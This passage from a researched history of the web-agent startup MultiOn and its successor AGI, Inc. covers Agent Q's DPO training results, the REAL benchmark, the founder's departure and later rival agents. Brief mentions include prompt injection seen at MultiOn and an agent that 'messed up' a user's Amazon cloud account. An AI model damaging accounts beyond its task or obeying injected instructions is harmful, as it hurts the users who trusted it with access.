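where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its old behaviour. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. Suppose the agent usually succeeds when it sets the party size before pressing "Find a table", and usually fails when it presses the button first. The model learns to prefer the first action on that page, even if both came from attempts with other mistakes in them.

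DPO learns from failed attempts, which ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts discards. It can train on stored records, so the partly trained agent does not have to return to a live website after every adjustment. In theory, if the values are accurate, the trained model should choose each action in proportion to its old probability times exp(Q/β), a rule very similar to the one used in IQ-Learn, Garg's 2021 method. In practice, the values are estimates that come partly from a critic the team never trained.

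### Half the products in a pretend shop

The first experiment used WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent must find a particular product. Putta and colleagues trained on 11,000 tasks and tested on 1,087 others. Their starting model, xLAM, had already learned from WebShop examples and succeeded 28.6 percent of the time. Further training on its own successful attempts raised this to 31.3 percent. Using DPO to train on whole attempts, both successful and failed, gave a success rate of 40.6 percent in the paper's text but 37.5 percent in a figure caption.

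The trained agent hardly ever looked past the first page of search results. Letting the model search a tree of possible actions during the task helped far more than training had. The original model reached a success rate of 48.4 percent with this tree search, and the full Agent Q system reached 50.5 percent, compared with an average of 50.0 percent for people.

The paper presents this as beating human performance, but on 1,087 tasks, half a percentage point is five or six products, which could easily be luck. The agent still failed half the time.

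### Booking tables on OpenTable

The second experiment took place on a live website. The agent had to find a restaurant on OpenTable, choose the date, time and party size, enter the customer's details and complete the booking. This took 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as WebShop. Putta and colleagues switched to Meta's Llama 3 70B model and report these success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
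|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 62.6% |
| Llama 3, trained on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| The same, then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Agent Q without the critic's scores | 75.2% |
| Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 trained on successes, with search during the task | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search during the task | 95.4% |

The paper's main result is that the agent's success rate rose from 18.6 to 81.7 percent after one day of collecting data. About three quarters of that gain came from the simplest step, training on 600 successful attempts. The new method added the last 14.5 points, which are harder to achieve. If errors were independent and the agent never recovered from one, those success rates over 13.9 steps would mean it went from getting 89 percent of steps right to 98.6 percent. That is a large improvement, but at the higher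 rate the agent would still finish only about 23 percent of 100-step tasks.

The 95.4 percent result is less useful to a company with customers. Tree search tries actions and goes back, but an agent can't go back after it has sent an email or paid for something. Putta and colleagues acknowledge this and say it limits the websites where Agent Q would be safe. Search is also expensive. At MultiOn's January rate of 3 cents a step, ten exploratory attempts to book one table would cost about $4.

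The scoring is also open to some doubt. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, judged each booking from the final screenshot and the list of actions. OpenTable's checklist is simpler than most, but even the judge that Xue and colleagues built a year later for general web tasks was sometimes wrong. The paper's sample of the agent's input and output contains a mismatch that would test such a judge. The user wants a table for two on 17 June, but the agent's plan is for four people on 22 May, presumably because someone pasted two examples together.

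### Why it did not work everywhere

In the November interview, Labenz said that Agent Q had reached about 95 percent in both experiments and had outperformed people. He was conflating two results, and Garg did not correct him. Labenz also asked why, if agents did so well on benchmarks, he would still expect to outperform MultiOn's.

Garg answered that his team had trained a model for each site. He said that a benchmark covers a narrow area, and that MultiOn's general agent would not perform as well until the company could train for every website in the same way. In the paper, for example, the xLAM model had already trained on WebShop but scored 0.0 percent on OpenTable, largely because it failed to follow the instructions for using a live site. Even the OpenTable agent was tested on the same kind of requests it had practised on, which a program had generated from restaurant names, dates and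 customer details.

Garg expected some skills to carry over between sites. Amazon, Target and Best Buy all have a search bar, product pages and a checkout, and he said that training on one shop helped a great deal with others. He thought that with enough sites, the agent would manage the rest of the web too. This is a reasonable guess, but he gave no measurements to support it. Training on more sites also won't remove the need for someone to define success for each task. A short checklist is enough for a restaurant booking, but it's much harder to write one for "plan a weekend in Paris", where the right answer depends on the person asking.

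MultiOn had hoped its agent would learn from users' corrections. Garg said this had produced "some millions" of trajectories, complete records of the pages and actions in an attempt, but their quality was too uneven to trust without heavy filtering. He was by then getting more from paid annotators.

### Football tickets

Labenz had been trying an unreleased MultiOn phone app just before that conversation. The app showed the browser as it worked, described its progress aloud and let him pause it or add instructions. He was in Detroit on the day before Thanksgiving, so he asked for tickets to the Lions' game and, separately, to the Michigan-Ohio State game.

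The agent understood both requests. It sometimes went through Google and sometimes straight to a ticket site, and its searches there worked. A few times, it then reported that it was having trouble finding the tickets, even though they were plainly on the screen.

Neither man knew why. Garg explained that the agent works from a different representation of the page than a person sees, so it may be able to press an invisible button but miss an obvious one. Labenz suspected that the ticket companies' long-running efforts to block bots were the cause. Labenz also tried ordering Thanksgiving dinner through Instacart, and had to give the agent his email address and then a confirmation code. This was a step back from what Garg had promised in January, when he spoke as if MultiOn had solved signing in from a phone.

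Labenz's test was limited to a handful of requests to a prototype, and he disclosed that he was a very small investor in MultiOn, which gave him a reason to judge it favorably. He found clear progress since the earlier versions but still concluded that the system was no substitute for a human assistant.

### Anthropic's computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, an API feature that let its Claude model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It was unreliable at first, as Labenz noted, but it offered developers much of what MultiOn had been selling them, and Anthropic had far more money. Labenz expected OpenAI to follow soon. OpenAI had briefed Garg on its agent plans by July 2023, according to a Reuters article published by Carrier Management. Garg said OpenAI was wary at that time of releasing an open-ended agent before it understood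 the risks.

Garg replied that computer use was a capability, not a product. He pointed to Perplexity in search and Cursor in programming as companies that had built successful products by concentrating on one niche. He argued that the big laboratories had little interest in narrow markets. Agent Q suited this strategy because it could make a cheap model very good at one site within days.

But it was a retreat from an agent for any website, and Garg hadn't quite accepted that. He told Labenz that consumers wanted too many different things for MultiOn to build a fixed workflow for each, but that a fully general model would take too much work to benefit a start-up within six months. He was looking for an approach between the two. Labenz asked whether MultiOn might simply run on Claude. Garg wouldn't say, though he mentioned his close relationship with Anthropic's team. His system had been able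 to swap one model for another since at least January.

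## Garg's move to AGI, Inc. and what became of MultiOn

Garg still spoke as MultiOn's founder and chief executive when Labenz interviewed him in the last week of November 2024, but less than four weeks later he had left. In MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024), a letter that was online by 21 December, Shaya wrote that Garg "has decided to depart the company to explore new things". Shaya signed the letter as CEO but announced no change of chief executive, so either he had taken over quietly or both men had been using the title.

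The first public sign of the new company came on 5 January 2025, when Garg joked in a post that someone had offered him $10 million for its name. He explained the company in Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, an undated interview that took place after 23 January, since he mentions Operator, the web agent that OpenAI released that day. By April he was speaking at Stanford as the founder and CEO of AGI, Inc.

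### Why he left

Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn's work in 2024 had been "very much about developer APIs" and business customers. He doubted that the many companies selling tools for building agents had a viable business, because few people had found clear uses for agents. He said most people who tried one were disappointed, and even Operator was "more of a toy". He wanted to find out what would make agents reliable and then build products for end users. He thought the hardest part was getting from 95 to 99 percent reliability, and that every decimal place after that would take far more effort.

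He also wanted better protection for payments and accounts, and said he had seen prompt injection at MultiOn. A year earlier he had told Labenz that the company had not yet faced a real attack. Either a real attack occurred during 2024, or he was counting the outside expert's security test.

These reasons explain a change of direction, but not why Garg had to leave to make it. Shaya announced much the same change in the December letter. He called the agent market crowded and said MultiOn would become "purely consumer-focused". Garg had told Labenz in November that MultiOn was still aiming at everyday use. The founders may have disagreed about what kind of company to build. Garg described AGI, Inc. as something like a research lab, while most of the people Shaya had just hired came from consumer products and marketing. No reliable source confirms or rules out a quarrel.

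In *OpenAI Offered Me a Million Dollar Job. I Said No* (Shibu, 2026), an interview for Entrepreneur magazine, Garg says he turned down nearly $1 million from OpenAI to start AGI, Inc. He had asked his Twitter followers what to do, and most of the 500 or so who voted told him to stick with the start-up. The article doesn't date the offer or include a comment from OpenAI. Shibu writes that Garg was only thinking about a company at the time, but Garg says it already had "amazing traction". The interview doesn't establish when or why he left MultiOn.

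### Was it a spin-out?

Cerebral Valley introduced AGI, Inc. as a spin-out from the MultiOn team, and Garg told Shibu that he had "spun a new lab out of that company". Shaya's letter mentions only a departure. In a strict spin-out, the parent company passes staff, technology or shares to the new one. In this case, there is evidence only that staff moved.

Garg said that some of MultiOn's founding members were running AGI, Inc. with him. Agent Q listed four MultiOn researchers besides Garg. Of those four, only Naman Garg is listed under AGI, Inc. on the new company's first paper, from April 2025. Pranav Putta and Sumeet Motwani are also co-authors, but are listed under Plato and the University of Oxford, respectively. Edmund Mills is not an author. The acknowledgments in a later version include Julia Kiseleva, a former Microsoft researcher whom Shaya had named among MultiOn's new hires, so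 some contact between the two groups evidently continued.

The Org, a directory of company staff, lists Garg as MultiOn's "Co-Founder & Chairman of the Board". If that is right, he kept a role after Shaya announced his departure. But the entry is weak evidence because it is undated and also describes him as MultiOn's current CEO.

No reliable source shows whether AGI, Inc. received MultiOn's models, data or code, or whether MultiOn's investors received shares in the new company. Shibu describes the $8 million that AGI, Inc. raised in June 2025 as its first funding round, which suggests that the company did not start with a large share of MultiOn's money.

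### Finding the same name twice

When Cerebral Valley asked how he had secured the name AGI, Inc., Garg said "it was a miracle". His team had simply tried to get it, he said, and it was available. He had told Labenz almost the same story in July 2023 about The AGI Company, Inc., MultiOn's legal name.

AGI, Inc. also calls itself "The AGI Company" and uses that name in its web address. Garg is unlikely to have come across the idea afresh in late 2024. He may have found that the shorter name was free and registered a second company, or he may have been retelling the discovery from 2023. He could also have taken the old legal entity, or just its name, with him when he left. Incorporation records could show which of these happened, but no published account cites them.

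### A small internet that stays still

MultiOn had found in its own testing that websites keep changing, and AGI, Inc.'s first release addressed this problem. For *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built copies of eleven popular websites and wrote 112 tasks for agents to do on them. Omnizon stands in for Amazon, UDriver for Uber, and OpenDining for OpenTable, where Agent Q had learned to book tables.

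The copies always start with the same prices, messages, free tables and date. Two agents tested a year apart therefore face the same task, and neither can spend real money. Each copy stores its current state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, in the browser. When the agent signals that it has finished, the test software compares the final state with the starting one. The agent scores 1 if every required change is there and 0 otherwise. If the task is to find information, a language model marks the answer against a list of criteria. Some tasks require both an action and an answer, and the agent passes those only if it gets both right.

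Garg and colleagues give an example of a mistake this method catches. An agent has to buy two items on Omnizon. It adds the first to the cart, clicks the wrong button for the second, and checks out anyway. A judge looking at the last screenshot, as in the Agent Q experiment, might see an order confirmation and accept it. REAL's check would find that the agent bought one item instead of the required two.

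Researchers can also simulate failures in the copies, such as UDriver not finding a driver. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent should report that it could not do them. MultiOn's old instruction never to give up might have hurt its performance on these tasks.

The first results, from the paper and from Garg, in *Introducing REAL Bench*, were low:

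| Who or what did the tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People, with three minutes per task | 96.4% |
| AGI Agent-0, the company's own agent | 45% |
| Anthropic's computer use | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 7.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini, o3 and GPT-4o ran inside the same basic agent, which AGI, Inc. supplied. The company's own Agent-0 beat Anthropic's system by only two or three tasks on a test the company had written, and the company had not yet released Agent-0 for others to try. OpenAI's agent scored half as much as GPT-4o did in the basic agent, though this may be due as much to a poor fit with the test software as to the agent itself. Garg wrote that the ready-made agents often stopped for no clear reason. Still, even the best systems completed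 fewer than half the tasks, far short of the 95 percent at which his "last mile" begins.

Garg also claimed that an agent that can do a task on a copy of a site should be able to do it on the real one. The results don't test this. The copies leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, and their layouts don't change. If ticket sites' defences caused the failures Labenz saw in MultiOn's phone app, REAL would not have reproduced them.

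The automatic check also has problems. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used all 112 tasks but relied on REAL's language-model judge because its researchers considered the judge more accurate than comparing stored states, though they give no figures. An exact comparison is consistent, but it could reject a correct result that the website saved in an unexpected form.

Later scores are much higher but hard to compare. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the top score, 75 percent, in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a database of results. But the database covers 233 items, and it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning twice, at 41 and 72 percent. Differences in the tasks each entry covers, or in the software around the model, could explain much of that gap.

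### From MultiOn to Please

Shaya had promised a new brand within two months. According to *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, a 2026 YesPress profile, he renamed MultiOn "Please" in January 2025, partly because people kept pronouncing the old name "MUL-chun". He also wanted a name that suited ordinary users more than developers.

The profile is not very reliable. It gives the company 33 staff around January 2024, when Garg put the number at six. It dates the $20 million funding round to May 2024 but also says that MultiOn was less than a year old then. The renaming itself is better supported, because the App Store listing for Please gives a MultiOn email address as its contact. The listing names the provider as Please Platforms, Inc., which could be MultiOn's old legal entity under a new name or a separate company.

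Please is an iPhone app for noting down ideas and turning them into plans with AI. Users can pass a job to trained human helpers called "Please Pros", according to *Please* on the App Store. The page was online in January 2026, a month before the launch date reported in YesPress. Shaya's original aim of help for everyone now depends partly on human assistants. Using people is a sensible solution when an agent gets stuck, but they cost more to add than software.

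The app was still in the store in April 2026. No reliable source reports how many people use it, when MultiOn's browser extension and API ended, or how the original investors have fared.

### Garg's agent moves to the phone

By the end of 2025, AGI, Inc. was targeting developers again. It described its business as subscriptions, an API and a software kit for enterprises and developers. Its main consumer product was an agent that operates a phone by voice. In April 2026, Garg described it to Shibu as a Siri that actually works, able to use any app to do things like call an Uber or answer email. An Android version was in beta, and he expected to announce an iPhone version within about a month.

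He said 500,000 people had joined the waiting list in about three months. No independent count supports the figure, and many of those people may have had only a passing interest, because the company had encouraged sign-ups with referral codes. He said revenue was $1 million or more and that he expected about $20 million in 2026.

Reliability was still a problem. Garg said the agent was good at tasks of under about 50 steps but easily made mistakes in tasks of 1,000 or more. One user complained that the agent had "messed up" an Amazon cloud account. The company responded by giving clearer guidance about what the agent was ready to do and by working more on safety.

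The new agent also identifies itself to websites more openly than MultiOn's extension, which produced clicks much like a person's. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* listed it in July 2026 as a verified bot that makes purchases for users. The agent signs its requests, so a website can check which company's agent is visiting. In September, on TWiT's technology podcast *Intelligent Machines*, Garg promoted small, specialized agents that run on the phone itself. This continues Agent Q's specialized approach.

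### Dots and Muse

By then much larger companies were selling agents similar to the one MultiOn had promised. In January 2024 Krishnan wrote that MultiOn's agent could use the web "with the same degree of autonomy and ability as a person". In December 2026 Fortune reported, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. They can also act without being asked, whereas MultiOn's extension started from a typed instruction.

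The price shows how much the economics of web agents have changed. At MultiOn's January 2024 costs, $20 would have paid for ten 20-step tasks with its most expensive models, or 33 to 50 with its cheapest. A subscriber who ordered lunch through the agent every day could have cost the company more than the monthly fee.

Distribution has changed even more. According to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). That is twenty times the size of AGI, Inc.'s waiting list and about a thousand times the size of MultiOn's beta in early 2024. Garg had told Shibu that AGI, Inc. was essentially alone in its market. That may still be true of voice control across a phone's apps, but Dots and Muse compete with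 it to handle many of the same errands.
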